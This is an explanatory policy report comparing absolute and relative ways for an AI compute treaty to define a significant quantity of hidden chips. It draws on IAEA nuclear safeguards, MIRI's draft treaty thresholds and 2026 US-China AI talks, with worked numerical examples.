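# Absolute danger versus relative catch-up as measures of significant AI compute

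## What is a significant quantity of AI compute, and why would a treaty need one?

A significant quantity of AI compute is the smallest amount of secretly held computing power that inspectors must be able to detect for a treaty limiting AI to work. In practice, "compute" means the specialised chips companies use to build AI systems. The phrase "significant quantity" comes from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses fixed amounts of plutonium and uranium. No treaty limiting AI compute is in force, and no government or international body has adopted a significant quantity for AI compute.

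A treaty would need to define a significant quantity because an inventory of millions of chips rarely matches the records exactly. Chips break, warehouses miscount, and smugglers moved some chips before anyone kept records. If the treaty demanded a perfect count, every lost crate would be a violation. Without an agreed figure, the parties would have to decide how large a gap matters while already arguing over one that inspectors had just found.

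A significant quantity of AI compute could be defined in two ways. Under the absolute measure, a hidden stock is significant if it is large enough to produce a dangerous AI capability, whatever anyone else has. Under the relative measure, it is significant if it is large enough to let a cheating party surpass the permitted frontier, the most capable AI that parties complying with the treaty may build.

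### Why proposed agreements count chips

Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability.

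The usual yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, each one the computing capacity of a single H100. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and a common working assumption is that they deliver half their rated speed. Write f for the speed of a chip, u for the share of that speed in real use and T for the time available. Then N chips deliver

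N × f × u × T

An H100-equivalent chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second at 50% utilization completes about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year (10^15 × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds). At that rate, DeepSeek-R1's training run would occupy 250 such chips for a year, or 3,000 for a month.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could police large runs because the chips are expensive and specialised, few firms make them, and frontier work takes thousands of them. Nvidia designs the largest share, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of the advanced designs, so inspectors can start counting chips at a few factories. Thousands of chips also draw megawatts of electricity, which an intelligence agency can look for.

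Ideas are much harder to count than compute. A better training method can be written in a short document and emailed across a border, yet it lets a developer get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. A limit fixed in FLOP therefore allows more capability as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into algorithms, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Interviews and whistleblowers may expose a secret project, but they do not produce a number that two governments that distrust each other can compare.

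A compute cap is the largest training run, or the largest stock of chips, that a treaty allows. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets both. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. The draft sets these limits low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous system. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

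### How inspectors would account for chips

Hidden compute means any AI chips, or any use of AI chips, that the inspectors do not know about. Estimating how much there might be is largely bookkeeping. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million H100-equivalents when it joins a treaty, and the inspectors total the accounts a year later.

| Entry in the ledger | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
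| Opening count | 1,000,000 |
| New chips delivered | + 300,000 |
| Chips exported | − 25,000 |
| Chips broken and scrapped | − 15,000 |
| Stock that the books predict | 1,260,000 |
| Stock that inspectors find | 1,255,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 5,000 |

Owners declare how many chips they hold at the start, and inspectors check these declarations by visiting data centres and reading serial numbers. Factories' production and shipping records show the deliveries, and each export should appear as a delivery in another country's ledger. Owners can remove a broken chip from the books only if they can show the remains. Inspectors then count again. The second count differs from the books by 5,000 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the stock, and nobody can explain the difference.

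A cheating party could falsify any line of the ledger. The IAEA expects cheats at nuclear sites to overstate discards, understate receipts, replace real items with dummies, and borrow material from another site during an inspection. All of these methods would work with chips. A data centre could certify working chips as scrap, or truck in a neighbour's servers the night before a visit. The opening count is probably the least reliable line, because it depends on finding chips that changed hands before the treaty existed. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police trace those chips through supply records, electricity use and short-notice inspections.

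A country could also cheat by running a forbidden training job on chips that the ledger records correctly, which a count of the chips cannot detect. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that can distinguish training from running a finished model.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors call the unexplained remainder "material unaccounted for", or MUF. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA gives the formula as

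MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the stock that the closing inventory finds. It is the same sum as in the chip ledger. At sites that handle discrete items, such as most reactors, the answer should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Plants that process powders and liquids always have some remainder, because every measurement carries an error. For a plant that reprocesses plutonium, the agency expects a standard error of about 1 per cent when the operator closes the books. With 800 kilograms in the balance, that comes to 8 kilograms, with no theft at all.

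Like nuclear fuel assemblies, AI chips are separate items with serial numbers. This makes them easier to track than plutonium solution, some of which sticks to the inside of pipes, and that is an advantage for a compute treaty.

The agency's significant quantity for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The agency pairs each quantity with a conversion time, which is how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. This time guides how quickly inspectors must notice a diversion. The detection goals in the last column come from the glossary's 2001 edition and apply to states where the agency has not concluded that there is no undeclared material.

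| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure oxides or similar compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

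For metal, the detection goal allows more time than conversion takes, so a state could have its bomb parts ready before an inspector who met the goal noticed anything. Even the mature nuclear safeguards system accepts some gap of this kind.

Doubling the amount of plutonium does not halve the time needed to shape it, so quantity and time are separate numbers. With compute, more chips can finish the same run sooner. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 63 H100-equivalents for a year or about 760 for a month. A significant quantity measured in chips therefore means little unless the drafters also state the response window, the time allowed for detecting cheating and acting on it.

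The kilogram figures reflect policy as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, disputes the common belief that 8 kilograms is the least plutonium that makes a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved its figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The IAEA is already short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among its member states. Negotiators over AI chips could expect the same fight, because those who pay for inspections or dislike hosting them will want the number to be large.

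### One gap in the books, two verdicts

The nuclear quantities are absolute. Eight kilograms of plutonium counts as one significant quantity no matter how many warheads other states have. An equivalent threshold for AI would be the number of hidden chips that could produce a dangerous capability, but AI researchers have no counterpart to the physics of a chain reaction from which to calculate that number. A treaty that caps AI also deliberately holds its members back, so a party that secretly breaks it, a defector, may gain a large lead over the others long before it reaches anything dangerous in itself.

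A hypothetical treaty, with invented figures, starts the permitted frontier at F = 10^25 FLOP of effective compute and lets it grow by P = 2 × 10^24 a year. Danger begins at C = 10^27. The defector's own AI starts behind the frontier, at D = 4 × 10^24. For a year, the defector runs the 5,000 chips missing from the ledger. For simplicity, this example counts each FLOP as one unit of effective compute and adds the hidden chips' FLOP to D.

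The 5,000 chips yield 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the defector's total to 8.4 × 10^25. By then the permitted frontier has reached 1.2 × 10^25, so the defector is at seven times the frontier but only 8 per cent of the dangerous level.

Under the absolute measure, the defector would need (10^27 − 4 × 10^24) ÷ (1.6 × 10^22), or about 62,000 chips, to reach danger within the year. A gap of 5,000 chips is far below that, so inspectors could record it without pursuing it. Under the relative measure, the defector would need (1.2 × 10^25 − 4 × 10^24) ÷ (1.6 × 10^22), or 500 chips, to overtake the frontier, so the same gap is ten times the significant quantity.

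Someone who cares only about catastrophe can reasonably accept the absolute verdict, since by assumption nothing the defector built in that year was dangerous. But a government that gave up its own lead to join the treaty, and has complied with it, now faces a rival seven times ahead and may well decide to leave.

### The state of negotiations in late 2026

Governments are not yet choosing between these measures. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They compare their plan with others' proposals, which include licensing and regulating AI developers tightly, running one joint international project so that countries have no reason to race, giving defenders powerful AI early, and having one side race ahead while it slows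 its opponents. The halt and the joint project would both need a chip count that rivals trust, since each depends on a promise that nobody is secretly building a competing system.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far produced much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury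 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that both had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reported outcomes limits training runs, requires a declaration of chip stocks or allows inspections.

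That week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy under licence because it is building up its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. Washington can learn something from these export controls about what American firms sell, but neither government gets a record of the other's stock of chips. American records don't include chips made in Chinese factories. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

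## How much hidden compute would be dangerous in itself?

Under the absolute measure, the hidden chips must carry a defector from its starting level D to the dangerous level C within the time T before someone stops the project. The number of chips the defector needs is therefore

N = (C − D) ÷ (f × u × T)

Suppose a defector already has a model at D = 10^26, the dangerous level is C = 10^28, and inspectors will find the project and shut it down in a year. These values are illustrative and don't come from any treaty or forecast. The defector needs another 9.9 × 10^27 units of effective compute. At about 1.58 × 10^22 FLOP per chip over the year, and again counting each FLOP as one unit, that takes about 630,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the defector would have to hide about 3 per cent of them.

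The starting level barely affects this result. A defector that began with nothing would need only about 6,000 chips more, because 10^26 is 1 per cent of the way to 10^28. The dangerous level matters far more, and so does the time available. With D still at 10^26:

| Dangerous level C | Chips needed with one year | Chips needed with three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
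| 10^27 | 57,000 | 230,000 |
| 10^28 | 630,000 | 2.5 million |
| 10^29 | 6.3 million | 25 million |

If C were 10^29 and inspectors could stop a project within three months, the defector would need more chips than the world has, so counting chips would hardly be worthwhile. The 6,300 chips at the other end of the table would fit in a building of under 2,000 square metres. Once C is well above D, a tenfold error in C produces about a tenfold error in the number of chips that could safely go missing under a treaty.

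### What the main dangers might take

The largest training runs so far give a point of reference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers publish few figures, so estimates for later runs are partly guesswork. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives a growth rate of four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, the largest runs of late 2026 would use 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and reach 10^28 about a year later. Cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running so many processors in parallel could slow the growth.

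Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train such a system, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a November 2025 post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains the treaty's caps. Developers fit formulas called scaling laws to small training runs, but these predict only how large a bigger model's errors will be when it guesses the next piece of unfamiliar text. Someone would still have to work out which level of error corresponds to which dangerous ability, and the test scores that might help link the two often match real-world ability poorly. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.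 The training runs of 2025 establish little more than that 5 × 10^26 FLOP did not produce superintelligence with that year's methods.

An AI that could do AI research by itself would probably arrive sooner, and it would speed up the search for better algorithms. In late 2025, MIRI thought such an AI might be a couple of years away, and cited OpenAI's plan to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If training runs kept growing at four to five times a year until then, the largest would use between 1 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A company's target is weak evidence, but it suggests that the dangerous level for this capability could be close to the 10^28 FLOP of the worked example, or below it.

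For help with mass-casualty weapons, the dangerous level of compute may already be below the frontier. MIRI reports that by late 2025 AI companies were saying they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help in developing biological or chemical weapons. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP can give that help, a defector starting at 10^26 needs at most 25,000 hidden chips for a year. Specialised models might need far fewer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations for general models and above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were not estimates of where danger begins, but about six H100-equivalents can perform 10^23 operations in a year, and no inspectorate could account for chips in such small numbers.

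For cyberattacks, the amount of hidden compute that would be dangerous depends on the defenders. AI models can already find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, but a software owner with an equally good model can find the same flaws and fix them. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which attackers have capable AI and critical systems are not yet fully hardened, though they allow that defenders might eventually harden them all. The dangerous level would therefore rise as defences improve, and a hidden model that would have been a serious threat one year might be a modest one the next. This weakens the claim that the absolute measure can ignore what everyone else has.

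### Running a model that already exists

The formula applies to a defector that still has to train a dangerous model. If it already has one, because it trained the model before the treaty, stole it or downloaded it, then D is at least as large as C and the formula gives zero or a negative number. Such a defector needs chips only to run the model.

Holding a large AI model in memory can take very few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, fills about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so 13 H100s can hold it, with a few more for working memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a group of 16 H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes, stay outside monitored sites.

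Sixteen chips could not serve many users at once. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for training, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than training did. A defector might also need a large installation to attack thousands of networks at the same time, but would not need one to get technical advice on a single weapon.

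Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, acknowledge a gap in their approach because it oversees only large-scale computing, and it is not clear that a frontier model must run at scale to be dangerous. Of the six verification methods they describe, only two might cover small deployments: security features inside the chips, and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are less promising because a small deployment involves few people. Power meters and similar sensors have margins of error large enough to hide a small deployment.

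Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must halt AI development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, a treaty would have to control running models as well as training them, which would mean more invasive inspections. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above their cap of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download, and their draft treaty would let people keep using them. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, inspectors could not enforce a low enough limit on hidden chips.

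### MIRI's case for 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips

MIRI would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but a developer learns a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. Anyone can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, so MIRI uses a compute cap as a proxy, although nobody yet knows how much compute a given capability requires. MIRI wants the cap high enough for the world to keep as much useful AI as it safely can.

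MIRI set the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP as a precaution, not as an estimate of the dangerous level. In late 2025, it believed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, although developers had trained some of them with hundreds of times that much compute. It set the cap far below them because it did not know how much more compute would be dangerous. It compares this to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should therefore brake hard.

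Some of that margin would disappear before the treaty began. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. By then a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1. MIRI calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts. Developers would need approval for runs above a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check that approved runs use only methods on an official list. But a secret research group could try new algorithms in runs too small to need approval, so MIRI also has to hope that 10^22 FLOP is too little for superintelligence even with those algorithms.

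Higher thresholds would have made inspection easier, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight, though it wanted the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

The 16-chip limit on unmonitored groups follows from the same thresholds. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. These times are half what the usual assumption of 10^15 FLOP per second would give, because MIRI assumes a low-precision number format in which an H100 works twice as fast. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily do a run that requires approval, but a forbidden one would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to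 eight.

Critics have objected that 16 is far too strict. At 10^15 FLOP per second and half speed, 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

One argument is that a treaty could allow bigger clusters because training runs at the 2025 frontier did not cause a catastrophe. Suppose the treaty is meant to keep an unmonitored cluster from matching that frontier for 50 years, and the defector's algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2025. The limit would then be about 64 chips.

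Nearly all of this disagreement is about the target. The critics measure the 16 chips against 5 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI measures them against 10^24, which is 500 times smaller and which the same chips would reach in four years at the critics' assumed speed. MIRI's thresholds post rejects the larger figure because the frontier models of 2025 might already have been close to dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms would make any later run of the same size more capable. The critics also allow for only a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which developers would achieve in about two years at a threefold gain each year. The 50-year calculation therefore works only if a ban on algorithm research holds for most of the other 48 years. MIRI's treaty contains such a ban, but MIRI does not want to depend on it alone.

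The critics have a stronger case on enforcement. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips, and a limit that inspectors cannot check does little to reassure the other side.

Even 16 chips may be too many to prevent one kind of violation, the further training of existing models. The draft bans such training beyond 10^23 FLOP so that nobody can greatly improve the models already in circulation. Sixteen H100s at half speed would pass that limit in about five months, or in two and a half at MIRI's faster rate. Four groups of 16 working together could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is why the draft forbids owners to network small groups of chips or rotate them between sites.

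MIRI does not say how many hidden chips the whole treaty could tolerate, but Scher and colleagues say that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. They were responding to the suggestion that inspectors could ignore existing chips because new production would soon outnumber them. If a country hides 100,000 chips while the world has a million, it holds 10 per cent of the stock. When the world has 20 million, its share is half a per cent, but the chips can still carry out the same training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments would be confident that no covert project exists if "nearly all" AI chips were accounted for and verifiably doing something else. Accounting for 99 per cent of 20 million chips would still leave 200,000 unaccounted for.

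### Fixed quantities in other work on verification

Baker and colleagues also use a fixed quantity, one that doesn't depend on any rival's capability. They call a data centre large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, and a project large-scale if it uses that much for several months. Running 5,000 H100-equivalents at half speed for three months would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the cap in MIRI's treaty.

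They chose the quantity to roughly track the compute that near-frontier developers use over time. A much higher threshold might miss future systems that threaten national security, and a much lower one would require inspectors to deal with ordinary consumer hardware. They expect policymakers to set more precise figures and revise them, and suggest that it may be practical to monitor only much larger stocks, in the hundreds of thousands of chips. Inspectors would apply an absolute threshold, but its level would change as the frontier moves.

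Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the quantity "above which a violation becomes possible". All computing capacity above it must be under some form of control, whoever owns it and however advanced other countries are. They do not set a level, but four of the treaty proposals they compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Their threshold measures the compute needed to break an agreement. This matches the compute needed to be dangerous only if the drafters set the agreement's limit at the dangerous level, which MIRI deliberately did not do. Under MIRI's treaty, 63 H100-equivalents would be significant because they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the drafters believed that danger began at 10^28 FLOP, the absolute measure would be 630,000 H100-equivalents.

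### No critical mass

Nobody has found an amount of AI compute equivalent to a critical mass, the least material that sustains a chain reaction in given conditions. Physicists can calculate a critical mass, and for a given shape and density of plutonium it is the same in any country's laboratory. Slightly less plutonium will not sustain a chain reaction.

Researchers disagree about whether AI becomes dangerous suddenly at some level of compute. A model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their scores jumped. Sceptics attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for getting steadily closer. *The role of compute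 thresholds for AI governance* replies that the exact result is often what matters, since people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. Neither view gives treaty drafters a usable number. If danger grows gradually, the threshold C is a political choice about how much of it to accept. If danger arrives suddenly, a real threshold exists, but developers will probably discover it only by exceeding it.

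The experts a treaty would consult disagree about what role training compute should play in setting thresholds. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) rated their agreement with 98 statements and were divided on this, though they broadly accepted that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

Better algorithms would undermine any value the drafters chose, because each hidden chip would contribute more effective compute. At the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues use, the 630,000 chips in the worked example could be matched by 210,000 after one year, 70,000 after two, 23,000 after three and 16 after a little under ten. The law journal article cites a slightly slower rate, a doubling every nine months, or about two and a half times a year.

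Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would reduce the number of chips needed from 630,000 to about 87,000, perhaps before inspectors knew about it. They also worry that methods outside deep learning, the approach behind nearly all current AI, might need far less compute from the start.

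A treaty could keep lowering its threshold for dangerous compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. But each reduction makes the remaining hidden compute harder to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent violations that require only a fixed amount of compute, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences, and mention limits on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain more time.

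The number of chips needed also depends on the skill of the team that is cheating. The formula covers one successful training run, and its value for utilisation assumes competent engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that an inexperienced team keeps its chips busy only a quarter of the time and wastes half its computing on failed runs and experiments. It would need about 2.5 million chips to reach 10^28. A team that kept to the standard 50 per cent, wasted nothing and had algorithms three times as efficient could get the same result with 210,000. A hidden stock of 500,000 chips would therefore be more than enough for the second team, but only a fifth of what the first would need.

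The same argument arose over nuclear safeguards in the mid-1990s, when Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's significant quantities were much too high. They said the amount of material a weapon needs depends on the skill of its designers, and that the agency's figures suited a state with little experience. A more capable state could divert less than one significant quantity and still have enough for a weapon. The IAEA did not change its figures.

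Skill probably matters more with compute than with plutonium. A weapon designer can reduce the plutonium in a bomb only to a limit set by physics, but nobody knows the least compute a very good team would need to build a dangerous AI. On Cochran and Paine's reasoning, the drafters of an AI treaty should choose the number that fits the most capable party they need to watch. The United States and China have most of the world's leading AI developers and would be best placed to hide large numbers of chips, so the inexperienced team's 2.5 million would be hard to justify for either of them.

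## How much hidden compute would let a defector overtake the permitted frontier?

Under the relative measure, the defector is chasing a target that may itself be moving. Over a time T, the permitted frontier grows from F to F + P × T, while N hidden chips raise the defector's level from D to D + N × f × u × T. The defector draws level when those two totals are equal, which gives

N = ((F − D) ÷ T + P) ÷ (f × u)

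The defector must gain (F − D) ÷ T on the frontier each year, which is the starting gap divided by the time available. It must also match P, the amount the frontier adds each year, to keep the gap from widening. Dividing this yearly total by f × u, one chip's output of about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a year, gives the number of chips the defector needs.

Suppose the defector starts at D = 10^26 and the treaty freezes the frontier at F = 5 × 10^26, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025. P is then zero. If inspectors would stop the project after a year, and each FLOP again counts as one unit of effective compute, the defector needs

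(5 × 10^26 − 10^26) ÷ (1.6 × 10^22) ≈ 25,000 chips

These values, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. The result is one twenty-fifth of the 630,000 chips the same defector needed to reach 10^28.

The starting level matters more here than under the absolute measure, because F is much closer to D than C is. A defector that had to train a new model from scratch would need about 32,000 chips, a quarter more, whereas reaching 10^28 from scratch required only 1 per cent more chips.

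### A frontier that keeps growing

If the treaty lets the frontier grow, the defector needs more chips, and extra time helps it less. With D and F as before:

| Time available | Frozen frontier (P = 0) | P = 10^26 a year | P = 10^27 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 |
| 1 year | 25,000 | 32,000 | 89,000 |
| 5 years | 5,000 | 11,000 | 68,000 |
| 10 years | 2,500 | 8,900 | 66,000 |

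If the permitted frontier is frozen, a defector can overtake it with very few chips by staying hidden long enough. Hiding for ten years requires a tenth as many chips as hiding for one, as it does under the absolute measure. If the frontier grows, the defector needs a minimum number of chips no matter how long it stays hidden. At P = 10^27 a year, that minimum is about 63,000 chips, and a defector with fewer falls further behind every year.

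Just above the floor, small differences in the hidden stock greatly change how long a defector would take to overtake the frontier. With the frontier growing by 10^27 a year, 100,000 chips would overtake it in about eight months, 70,000 would take nearly four years, and 60,000 would never overtake it. An inspectorate's estimate is therefore valuable if it can distinguish 60,000 missing chips from 100,000, but of very little use if its error is 50,000 either way.

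Holding P constant is a simplification, because AI developers have tended to multiply their training compute each year rather than add a fixed amount. Suppose the permitted frontier doubles every year from 5 × 10^26. A defector with a fixed stock of 100,000 hidden chips would pass it after about four months, lead for roughly three years, and then fall behind as the frontier grew faster. With fewer than about 55,000 chips, it would never get ahead. Against a frontier that grows like this, a defector that cannot keep adding chips can only overtake early, so a chip that goes missing in the first year of the treaty helps it more than one that goes missing in the fifth.

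### What it means to overtake

The formula compares the effective compute behind two AI systems. A government that fears a rival's lead may define that lead differently, which would change the number of chips needed to overtake the frontier.

Training run size is the easiest measure to work with, but a larger run is weak evidence of an advantage. If the defector's run is 1 per cent larger than the frontier's, the defector has overtaken the frontier by the formula's standard, but users would struggle to tell the two models apart.

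Governments presumably care about whether a defector has a more capable model, and effective compute is only a proxy for that. A secret project that concentrated its compute on hacking might lead the world in hacking while trailing the permitted frontier in everything else. It would still appear safely behind in a comparison of total compute.

A defector might also pull ahead through faster research. Developers test ideas in many small training runs before committing to a large one, and the number of chips available for these experiments limits how quickly they learn. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can check whether the companies are slowing down. Their hypothetical sample disclosure assigns 64 per cent to research and development that makes models more capable, 19 per cent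 to serving customers and 7 per cent to idle chips. The 64 per cent covers experiments, producing training data, training better models, and running AI inside the company to support this work. The disclosure does not separate experiments from the final training run, and developers rarely publish that split.

The split between experiments and the final run matters because a defector may not have to repeat the experiments. If the final run takes a quarter of a developer's research compute, a defector that had to run its own experiments in the same proportion would need about 100,000 chips in the example, not 25,000. A defector that could follow a published recipe might need few experiments, and so little more than 25,000 chips.

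A secret project also has no customers to serve, so it can use all its chips for research. If a lawful developer has a million H100-equivalents and divides them as in the sample disclosure, it has 640,000 for research, and a defector could match its research with 640,000 hidden ones. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow down by moving chips from research to customers. In their example, research gets 20 per cent, so the defector would need 200,000. The hidden stock needed to match the lawful company's research would fall by more than two-thirds, even though the company would own as many chips as before.

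Finally, overtaking could mean having more chips to run the finished model, which is the hardest lead to gain in secret. If a model with a trillion parameters occupies 16 H100s, 25,000 hidden chips could hold about 1,600 copies. A lawful developer using half a million chips to serve its customers could hold about 31,000, so the defector would have a twentieth of the capacity. A slightly better model on so few chips would not help much in a contest that depends on the volume of work, such as automating a country's research laboratories. But it might be enough to find a flaw in a rival's network, because that takes only one good answer.

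Of these, the larger training run usually takes the fewest chips, so inspectors who used it as the test would investigate soonest. They would also spend effort on stocks too small to give anyone a lasting lead. A test based on research speed or running capacity would reduce such investigations, but treaty members would have to accept that a rival might secretly build the world's best model before inspectors considered its hidden chips significant.

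### Before a "meaningful unauthorized advantage"

The relative idea also appears in work that never mentions significant quantities. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want verification to give early and reliable warnings, where "early" means before a nation gains any "meaningful unauthorized advantage" in developing advanced AI. This standard is relative because an advantage depends on where the other parties are. But the violations they want inspectors to look for are absolute: training runs above a fixed FLOP threshold or without a licence, and data centres larger than an agreed size.

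A defector far behind the frontier might complete a run above the FLOP threshold without gaining a lead over anyone. It would still be in violation, and on a strict reading it would also have an "unauthorized advantage", because it would be further ahead than the rules allow. Drafters who read the phrase that way would set the significant quantity below the number of chips needed to overtake the permitted frontier.

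"Meaningful" pulls the other way, because it suggests that a lead has to be of some size before it counts. Let m be the lead that drafters regard as meaningful, so that the defector must reach m times the frontier. With a frozen frontier the formula becomes

N = (m × F − D) ÷ (f × u × T)

In the example, a defector needs about 57,000 chips to reach twice the permitted frontier within a year and about 310,000 to reach ten times the frontier. At the past growth rate of four to five times a year, the first lead is roughly equal to six months of progress and the second to a year and a half. A government that would tolerate a rival six months ahead could therefore accept more than twice as many missing chips as one that would tolerate no lead.

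T depends on what "early" means. The defector's chips keep running while other countries decide how to act on a warning. If inspectors take six months to discover a project and the response takes another six, the defector has a year and needs 25,000 chips. If discovery takes a year instead, the defector has eighteen months and needs only about 17,000 chips. Slower inspectors therefore have to be able to find smaller stocks.

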